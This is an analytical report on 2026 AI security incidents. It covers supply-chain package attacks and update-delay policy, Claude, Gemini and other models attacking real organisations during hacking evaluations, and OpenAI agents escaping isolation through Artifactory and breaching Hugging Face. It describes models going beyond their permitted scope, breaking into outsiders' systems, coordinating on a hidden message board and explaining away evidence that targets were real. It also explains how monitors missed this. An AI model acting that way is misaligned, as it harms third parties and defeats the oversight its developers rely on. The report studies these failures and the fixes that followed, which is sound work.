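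The incident also shows how a security problem can spread through a chain of suppliers. Hackers used credentials from Trivy to infect LiteLLM, which led to the breach at Mercor. Data from Mercor then reportedly helped the forum's members find Mythos. A review of Anthropic's direct suppliers might have covered Mercor but would probably have missed Trivy.

### How long to wait before updating

Malicious releases of popular packages are often available only briefly, because security companies constantly scan new versions. The table shows four examples from the spring of 2026.

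| Package | How long the malicious versions were available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | About 40 minutes | VentureBeat |
| Axios, March | About 3 hours | CPO Magazine |
| Bitwarden's command-line tool, April | 93 minutes | *TanStack and the provenance gap* |
| TanStack, May | Several hours; npm removed them the same evening | Rescana |

A one-day wait would have avoided all four. But people caught these attacks quickly, and malware that went unnoticed for a week could outlast a short wait. The TanStack case suggests that waiting can work even if other people don't install the package first and get infected, since an outside researcher raised the alarm within half an hour.

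Delaying updates is also risky, because many new versions repair flaws. Once a flaw becomes known, attackers can target anyone who has not updated. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from the discovery of a flaw to a confirmed method of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. At that speed, if a fix comes out the day a flaw is discovered, a company that waits a day to install it is exposed for about 14 hours after attackers have a working method, and one that waits a week is exposed for more than six days. CAL-CSIC therefore advises organisations to repair critical flaws faster.

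A sensible policy therefore treats routine updates and urgent repairs differently. OpenAI has adopted a minimum release age and VentureBeat recommends one, but neither specifies a length. The evidence from these attacks supports a minimum of at least one day for routine updates, and three days would also cover most weekends. A week is reasonable for packages whose new features nobody needs soon. The minimum has to apply to employees' computers as well as build servers.

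Some situations call for an exception:

- If a fix repairs a serious flaw that attackers could reach in the developer's own systems, the team should install that version immediately and keep the wait for everything else.
- Before making the exception, someone should confirm the flaw through an independent security notice. An attacker could easily describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.
- If an installed version turns out to be malicious, the team should remove it without delay and replace every credential the computer could reach. traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own account, gives similar advice about credentials.

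Pinning software to fixed versions works well with a waiting period for new releases, because nothing changes until someone approves an update. Pinned versions also need regular review, since a version that nobody updates keeps its known flaws.

Developers can also stop packages from running code during installation unless an engineer has allowed it. According to the technical blog Crawley Systems, the great majority of npm packages work equally well without installation code. Blocking it would not have fully protected TanStack's users, because part of that malware ran when a program loaded the package.

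According to devtake, GitHub, which owns npm, has outlined a plan for staged publishing, in which new packages would go through a review period before release. This would protect small companies that never set their own waiting period before installing new packages, but urgent fixes would still need a faster route.

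## Test environments connected to the internet by mistake

Irregular, an Israeli security firm that tests AI models before release, builds simulated company networks where developers can measure how well their models hack. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of these networks had an open connection to the internet, and that Claude models had used that connection to break into the systems of three real organisations.

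### Why these tests run without safeguards

Developers measure a model's hacking skill before release to decide which protections it needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides a piece of information, the "flag", on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

Anthropic's public models run with classifiers, separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited uses such as writing malware. A hacking test run with the classifiers on would show whether they work, rather than how well the model can hack. When Anthropic later ran three of its classifiers over the records of the July incidents, each one triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions described an attack.

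With the classifiers off, the remaining barriers are the model's safety training and the isolation of the test system. Anthropic left the safety training in place, but it is a weak barrier when the exercise instructs the model to attack something. Protection therefore depends almost entirely on isolation. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, the correct setup of the test environment.

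Isolation also makes a test less realistic, because real attackers look things up and download tools. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this reason. A firm that runs both isolated and connected tests has to configure network access correctly for each one.

### What Anthropic found in July

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents across six runs. It contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, but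 had still not reached one of them when it published its findings on 30 July.

In every case, Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Claude did have internet access. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

One of Irregular's fictional companies shared its name with a real website, which Claude attacked in four runs. In another incident, Claude published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third incident, it broke into an unrelated company's application. Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The most serious known result was access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

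The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything either. A competitor's disclosure, not an alarm at Anthropic or Irregular, prompted the search.

### The incident that the first search missed

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed it. Anthropic had a huge number of records to examine and wanted to publish quickly, so it relied on AI agents, which overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August, at least six months after the incident, while gathering records for METR's planned independent review of the incidents.

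Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The second search was sounder because it looked for traces of a connection almost everywhere. The first covered only the runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, but a mistaken belief about which tests were connected had caused the problem.

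In the January run, Anthropic itself had also misconfigured the software that ran the test, so the model's command for abandoning the task did not work. The model first tried the command after accidentally making its target unreachable. It tried to give up seven more times, and along the way it broke into an outsider's machine. A working command would probably have ended the run before the break-in.

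### The limits of checking afterwards

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. Sampling often misses rare events, and only about one run in 23,500 in the July search led to a break-in. If a reviewer picks 1% of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six runs that led to break-ins is about 6%. With a 10% sample, the chance is about 47%.

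Reading every record can still miss incidents. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reads records after a run, would have caught these. In the run that published the malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions, because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%.

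Irregular similarly argues in its own defence that records of hacking tests are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security tools raise alarms all the time. It says real break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec called this "a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

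Elze's criticism seems fair, because nobody had to judge Claude's intentions to find the fault. In a sealed test, any connection to a public address is an error, whatever the model is doing with it. Experts similarly told CNBC that monitoring could have detected the internet connection in time to stop the test, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

The UK AI Security Institute caught a problem of its own much faster. It had deliberately given models internet access in a test that started on 25 July. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model took part, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The institute had reason to watch the connection because it knew about it, while testers who think a network is sealed may see no reason to monitor its internet traffic.

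Even a perfect review of finished runs comes too late to prevent harm. The registry's own security systems removed the malicious package less than an hour after it went online, but it had already run on real machines.

Anthropic's first explanation was also hasty. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it kept its finding about the open connection but withdrew part of the explanation, after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

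### Who set the rules and who checked them

Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional company names. Anthropic wrote the instruction stating that there was no internet access. Neither company knew the statement was wrong, although someone could have found out by trying to open a public web page from a test machine.

Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests, watch the logs during them, or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. It says both companies could have done more of this reading.

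The exact cause is still somewhat unclear. Anthropic refers to both a "misunderstanding", in which the two companies expect different things from the test, and a "misconfiguration", in which somebody chooses the wrong setting even if the companies agree.

There is some evidence for each. An unnamed source quoted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) said that Irregular and the developers were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. The source also said the tests were typically connected to the internet, so somebody at Irregular may have thought the open connection was normal. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described a simpler error in November. He said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*).

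Irregular now plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test with its customers. This should prevent misunderstandings, but an engineer could still choose the wrong setting. Checking for internet access before each run would catch both kinds of error.

Irregular's explanations of how its fictional name matched a real domain are also confusing. The firm says it normally checks that fictional names don't belong to real companies or websites, but missed this one because of human oversight and because the real domain was little known. It also warns that people can register new domains that match old fictional names. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that these explanations imply different causes and that Irregular did not say which one applied. Rechecking names regularly, as Irregular proposes, helps mainly if the real domain appeared after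 the firm designed the test. The matching name would have done no harm if the test had run on a sealed network.

Lahav also cited time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. Lahav's account is more direct evidence that haste contributed to a misconfiguration than the public accounts of the earlier leaks. It also fits the testers' complaints about shorter access to new models. But Lahav has an interest in this explanation because it shifts some of the blame away from Irregular.

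Time pressure also explains the original mistake better than it explains why the mistake went unfixed for months. Models reached the internet through Irregular's environment in January and were still doing so in July. During those months, staff at Irregular or any of its customers could have tested the connection in minutes.

### Other developers that used the same firm

At least three other developers had incidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. This was separate from the Hugging Face incident, although eSecurity Planet counts Hugging Face among the cases linked to Irregular.

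Meta's case became public two days later in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the model, a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1, had changed a website's database.

Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. It had known since late July but thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google said the incidents caused no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

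| Developer | Date of incidents | What the models entered | How the developer found out | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026; others from April | Real systems in four incidents | Its own searches | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not reported | One website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | One outside organisation | Irregular told it | By 6 August |
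| Google | May | Three companies' systems | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

Adding up the third column would probably overstate the number of victims, because Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same real domain.

Irregular has been slow to give a full count. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined on 7 August to say whether other customers were affected. The firm later told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably knew about Google by 7 August. Later in August, Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish its findings until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, although Google had not yet disclosed anything. A testing firm has good reasons to protect its customers' confidentiality, but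 doing so leaves the public dependent on each developer's decision to disclose.

Few firms can do this kind of work. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who runs the start-up Von AI, named Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among them in comments to CNBC, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026). When several developers rely on one tester, a single wrong setting can affect them all. One customer could have protected them all by testing the connection and reporting the fault, but apparently none did so before July.

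Other testers have started checking their own records. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders during its tests. This result is encouraging but not final, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

### The changes Anthropic made

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It resumed them after introducing new rules and monitoring, which it described on 31 August. The table matches the main changes to the failures behind the incidents.

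| What went wrong | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| The test network had an open connection | By default, the environment may connect only to the model's own service |
| Nobody tested the isolation | Partners should verify the configuration before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision |
| Instructions made a false claim and set no boundaries | Instructions must state what is off limits and use commands such as "You should not access the internet" |
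| Some targets were unreachable | Partners should confirm that each exercise is solvable |
| Nobody stopped the runs while they were happening | Monitors should end a run that leaves its permitted scope and alert a person |
| Later reviews covered only samples | Automated monitoring now covers most internal use of AI agents |

The network rule is probably the most important. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that developers and security firms are reconsidering how they run these tests. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will first work with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the test's limits.

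Better instructions are a weaker protection. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with the malicious package and inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise. Claude stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 steps, so an instruction at the beginning might have had little effect by the end. In the UK institute's test, OpenAI's model used outside accounts and services even though the instructions named the permitted networks. However, the institute had not told the models how they could use the internet.

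Like Irregular, Anthropic had misconfigured some of its test systems. When it checked its own recent tests of unreleased models, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

The August changes do not clearly address two of the failures. No change deals with fictional names that match real ones, which Anthropic has apparently left to Irregular. The changes also do not include a test of the command that lets a model abandon a task, even though that command failed in January.

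The new rules also leave much of the checking to the firms that build the tests. Anthropic promised in July to do "more rigorous assurance work" with these suppliers, but it has not said whether its own staff will test a supplier's network before a run. A developer that controlled an automatic test of the network's isolation would no longer have to rely on the supplier's claims.

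## Missed warnings and an early restart at OpenAI

Anthropic went months without noticing that some of its test networks had an open connection. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in their own research systems in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July 2026. These signs came before the company's most serious incident, in which OpenAI models under test got past their isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems.

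OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest record of what staff saw and decided. The company was reporting on its own conduct, but it had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check the key findings. The report gives the times of many events to the minute but doesn't name anyone who made the decisions.

### How OpenAI had set up its research systems

OpenAI trains and tests models in a shared research environment. Each run gets its own container, an isolated workspace with tools such as a browser and a command line. A separate set of rules controls which networks the container can reach.

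Many tasks need extra software packages. OpenAI did not want containers to contact public registries directly, so it hosted JFrog's Artifactory, a service that downloaded packages and passed them on. This reduced direct contact with the outside, but the service itself could reach the internet, and many workloads used it, including some that OpenAI wanted to keep apart.

Many of these workloads also shared an Artifactory credential by design. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential, but without exploiting any flaw, agents could use it to leave files that other agents would find. Agents used these files as an improvised message board. A separate credential for each run would have made it easier to tell which run left each file.

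The network rules varied by workload. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a controlled cache. OpenAI says it was balancing security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. The variation probably made warnings harder to interpret, because internet use that broke the rules in one run might be allowed in another.

Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack, a technology news site, that giving agents access to such a service was "entirely unnecessary". Agents could request packages, and a person or another program could put them in a folder that the agents could only read. This would slow some research, but OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment after the incident, so it evidently concluded that the research could continue without it.

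Like Anthropic, OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the safeguards that protect its public products. It also left out its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. A monitor can check reasoning without blocking the model's actions, so the purpose of the test does not explain why OpenAI left the monitors out.

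Some of the tasks were faulty too. On 8 May, OpenAI gave a model a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive but gave the model no internet access. The model looked for another way to reach the files. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, and says unstable infrastructure and "subtle misconfigurations", combined with the scale of its training, make such tasks hard to eliminate. ExploitGym, the hacking test at the centre of the July incident, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

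### Warnings from May to July

The table follows the technical report. Where the last two columns say "not reported", OpenAI has not published the information.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | An internal team | Not reported |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | On-call responders | To let the test continue |
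| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and an investigation found that agents had taken control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | To take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Not reported | To restart; OpenAI does not say who approved this |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts | Incident responders | To stop the tests |

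The first message on the board dates from 12 May. By 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. Two separate barriers had failed, the one between runs and the one around the whole environment. OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it warned anyone.

On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run also created a Hugging Face repository using credentials that other people had left exposed. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion, but its models were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into the company's servers. Nothing in the technical report suggests that staff knew.

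OpenAI had a clearer chance to act after the alert of 27 June. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network, but they advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain why. The responders may have expected a hacking test to look like an attack, a difficulty Irregular described with its own records. But they knew the agents were misusing a shared service that was not part of the exercise.

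Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before that alert and kept them until 5 July. If responders had stopped the run on 27 June and inspected the service, they might have discovered this eight days earlier.

OpenAI did not respond fully until an outage interrupted people's work, which the forbidden messages in May and June had not done. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable, and the next day a monitoring alert led responders to investigate. They found an unauthorised account and altered settings, which meant that someone had taken over the service at administrator level. They shut the service down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

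### Why the first repair failed

OpenAI opened the security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt Artifactory online about five and a half hours later. Over 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

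The repair closed the route that responders had found, but OpenAI still assumed that a service connected to the internet could safely sit between the models and the outside world. Agents then used a different flaw in the same service. Neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about this flaw, so it could not have been patched in advance. But the models had just spent weeks finding weaknesses in Artifactory, so OpenAI had good reason to expect them to find another.

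The people leading the repair also lacked information that others at OpenAI had. OpenAI's post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside the technical report, says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to these leaders. Yet the internal team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had seen it in June. If the leaders had known about it, they could have recognised that agents in separate runs had been exchanging methods for weeks. That would have called for a review of the whole environment, whereas a single compromised server seemed to need only a rebuild.

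Rebuilding the service wiped the message board as a side effect, which removed the agents' shared notes but did not change the models. Mowshowitz points out in *What Happened* that OpenAI went on training the models that had learned while the board was available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for probing the systems around them. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had set up a new board.

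Trying to open a public web page would have exposed Irregular's open networks, but it might not have exposed the weakness in OpenAI's environment. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so anyone who ran that check through the service could have concluded that the isolation worked. OpenAI also says it had tested and validated the environment before the incident. The weakness appeared only when capable models tried persistently to escape. Before restarting, OpenAI needed to have a model try to escape under close supervision, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

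### Eleven days without an alarm

OpenAI did not act on any alarm between 8 and 19 July. During that time, its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, identified about 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on the board.

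Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's systems and was not directly related to Hugging Face. Agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where a security tool detected unusual activity at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. That is short for a human investigation, but the agents did considerable damage in that time, reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

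OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. OpenAI realised at this point, on 20 July, that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

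OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and accepts slightly more blame in the accompanying post, where it says they "should have". The Next Web goes further than either in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might well have prevented the intrusion, but only if it had been better than the 5 July response, which failed to prevent it despite coming six days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

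### Was haste to blame?

The most direct evidence of schedule pressure comes from a *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the incident, two employees emailed senior executives about the safety of model testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper's reporters had seen the messages. The investigation's opening, quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), adds that the employees thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

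This is stronger evidence than the public has about any of the earlier leaks at other developers, because it shows executives giving the schedule as their reason for continuing. The employees' concern also matches OpenAI's later acknowledgment that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the July tests, but the emails do not show that these were the same tests. An internal research prototype was responsible for most of the intrusion. OpenAI never planned to release it, so it had no launch date of its own. OpenAI did release a second model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol.

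Competition may have affected how OpenAI trained its models as well as how fast it tested them. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* reproduces the opening of a news report sourced to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. They said OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic to build models with the best hacking skills. Some said that after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, the company was told these methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If so, OpenAI could have reduced the risk by training differently, without changing its release dates.

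In the week OpenAI disclosed the incident, The Stack wrote of a "rush to vet an unreleased model", although no one had yet published evidence about deadlines. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast over four years and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. His comment appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *New York Times* investigation.

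According to the same summary, independent researchers said they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, OpenAI's source code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI did not take their reports seriously at first. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every report seriously and acts on researchers' findings immediately, but conceded that it had to improve its security faster. If the researchers are right, OpenAI mishandled warnings about much more than its test systems.

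Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has offered a different explanation. In a blog post quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, he wrote that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". This fits the decision of 27 June quite well, because someone who doubted that the agents could get out of the research network would see little reason to interrupt an expensive test.

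But at least one OpenAI engineer did not underestimate the models. On 1 July, six days before the restart, Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models might try to take over the system they run on "in an overzealous fashion". According to The Stack, he recommended microVMs, small virtual machines that separate each workspace from its host more strongly than containers do. OpenAI did not require them for every workload in its research environment until 20 July. MicroVMs would not have closed the route through Artifactory, but the delay is another sign that one part of the company was slow to act on what another part knew.

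The published documents do not show how much haste contributed to the two most important decisions. OpenAI's technical report does not explain why the June responders let the test continue, who approved the July restart, or whether a deadline influenced either choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent review did not cover the warnings in May and June. The company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled those warnings.

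More evidence may come from state authorities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

Schedule pressure probably helps explain why OpenAI tested its models with too little monitoring. It is a less likely explanation for the response on 27 June, when responders had the relevant facts but seem to have misjudged them. Whatever the reason, OpenAI was quick to resume hacking tests, restarting them two days after learning that agents had taken over one of its services. Waiting another week would have helped only if somebody had used the time to collect the earlier observations or test the rebuilt service by attacking it.

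### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. It also paused some of its other training. In August it described longer-term changes, some of which were still under development:

- **Network access.** Research systems may contact only a small set of approved destinations. Technical controls keep high-risk workloads off the internet, including by way of other services, and stop a workload from changing its own network rules.
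- **Isolation.** Risky code has to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the workspace and an independent set around the whole cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads can still reach.
- **Repeated testing.** OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to check regularly whether the isolation still holds. It notes that gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.
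- **Monitoring.** Chain-of-thought monitors must now cover all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.
- **Escalation.** OpenAI is defining which kinds of model behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.
- **Stopping a test.** The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

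OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The breach began on 11 July, so the alarm would have come at least nine days before the actual one on 19 July. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. They may be less reliable at recognising new kinds of misconduct.

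An earlier alarm would not have been enough without a rule about what to do next. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, but responders let the test continue even though they had investigated the alert and understood much of what was happening. The new rule reverses the burden of proof for severe alerts. If OpenAI's system had rated the June alert as severe, the rule would have required responders to pause the test, because they had established that the activity was real. The rule therefore depends on the severity ratings, which OpenAI was still developing in August.

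Restarts now depend on the particular workload and require monitoring, a review and restrictions on the workload's network access. OpenAI has not said publicly who conducts the review or whether the reviewer must be independent of the team waiting for the results.

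## Whether releasing faster makes software less secure

OpenAI executives said they pressed on with model tests because of the release schedule. The day after Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, blamed "process errors" that he said were part of an "incredibly rapid release cycle", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued instead that the lesson of the leak was to go faster.

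Smith's remark is an admission, but a commercial chief loses little by telling customers that the company ships quickly. It also doesn't show whether the trouble came from the number of releases or from how the team made each one.

### The case for more approvals

When AI agents multiply a company's output and the launch date doesn't move, reviewers have less time for each change. Roy Paz of LayerX told Nolan that large companies guard against this with several checks, "like a vault requiring several keys to open". If a second person has to review each release first, one person's wrong click cannot publish anything.

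Code review also has uses that are easy to forget when changes queue up. *Make the change easy, then make the easy change* (Dudycz, 2026) applies G. K. Chesterton's advice that nobody should remove an old fence across a road before finding out why someone put it there. Dudycz has never been fond of pull requests but has always defended the review that comes with them.

One of those uses is teaching reviewers how a system works, which the Claude Code team has partly given up. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete picture of the code. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which no human colleague could have followed. This may be a sensible way to review code that Claude mostly wrote, but it weakens the case for a second human approver, who might not know enough about the product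 to notice a file that doesn't belong.

Approvals are also slow. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, apenwarr (2026) offers the rule of thumb that each layer of approval multiplies the elapsed time by ten, and that nearly all of the extra time is waiting. A bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes half a day with a colleague's review, and about a week if a team of architects must approve a design first. apenwarr admits that the rule has no theoretical basis. If it is roughly right, a team that releases every two days has time for a colleague's review but not for a week of design approval, unless it lets several releases wait in the queue at once.

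### Cherny's case for more automation

Cherny said that Anthropic's process for releasing Claude Code had a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly", NDTV reports. According to ITPro, he also told colleagues and critics that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and blamed "the process, the culture, or the infra". Nobody lost their job. The Times of India's *Anthropic's Boris Cherny who made Doomsday prediction for engineers wants more automation* paraphrases his remedy as going faster rather than slower, by automating the steps that people keep getting wrong and having Claude check the results.

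The reasoning is sound about the manual step. A second person reading the same checklist would not help for long, because both readers would get bored, but a program can run the check the same way on every release.

The argument for releasing faster is that each release can be smaller. If a release contains one change and something breaks, engineers know where to look. They can test that change alone and undo it without losing anyone else's work. Wolff's *Engineering at AI Speed* describes how the Claude Code team ships to customers every weekday, hears from users quickly and once withdrew a feature within about two weeks.

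Frequent releases helped Anthropic fix its quality problems quickly in April 2026. It removed the word limit in the system prompt after four days and had resolved all three faults by version 2.1.116 on 20 April, 28 version numbers after the release that exposed the source code. A company that shipped once a quarter would have needed an emergency release to fix them as quickly, using a procedure that its engineers rarely practise.

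### Why small releases help with some errors and not others

A release can introduce errors through the changes it contains, such as a bug in a new feature, or through the release process itself, such as a forgotten packaging step. For example, a team might have 100 changes to ship, with a 1% chance of a bug in each change and a 1% chance of a packaging mistake in each release.

| | 4 releases of 25 changes | 100 releases of 1 change |
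|---|---|---|
| Expected bugs | 1 | 1 |
| Changes to search when a bug appears | 25 | 1 |
| Expected packaging mistakes | 0.04 | 1 |

Splitting the work into small releases leaves the number of bugs the same but makes each one much easier to find. It also gives the team 25 times as many chances to make a packaging mistake. To keep the expected number of these mistakes the same, the team would have to cut the chance of one from 1% to 0.04% per release. People following a checklist are unlikely to be that reliable, so a team that wants to release this frequently has to automate packaging.

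Undoing a release is also much less useful when the error is a leak. The harm from a bad release has two parts:

total harm = harm done at release + harm per day × days until repair

Most of the harm from an ordinary bug builds up while it remains unfixed, so a team that can ship a fix the next day keeps the harm small, but when a company publishes a secret, most of the harm comes from the initial disclosure. Engadget's *Claude Code leak suggests Anthropic is working on a 'Proactive' mode* reports that people had copied the source code more than 50,000 times before Anthropic acted. The next version of Claude Code could leave out the source map that exposed the code, but people would still know what they had read.

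Gradual rollouts also contain leaks less well than they contain bugs. Sending a buggy version to only 1% of users spares the other 99%, but if that version contains the company's source code, a single user can copy and publish it.

A leaked password or key falls somewhere in between, because its owner can revoke it to stop further use but can't recover anything that somebody has already downloaded with it. Speed is valuable here, and xAI acted too slowly when it took two months to deal with its first leaked key.

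### What surveys of software teams show

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software teams about how often they deploy new versions and about their change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a fault needing a fix or a reversal. Before AI coding tools became common, DORA repeatedly found that teams that deployed often tended to have lower failure rates. Much of the industry's confidence in frequent releases comes from those results.

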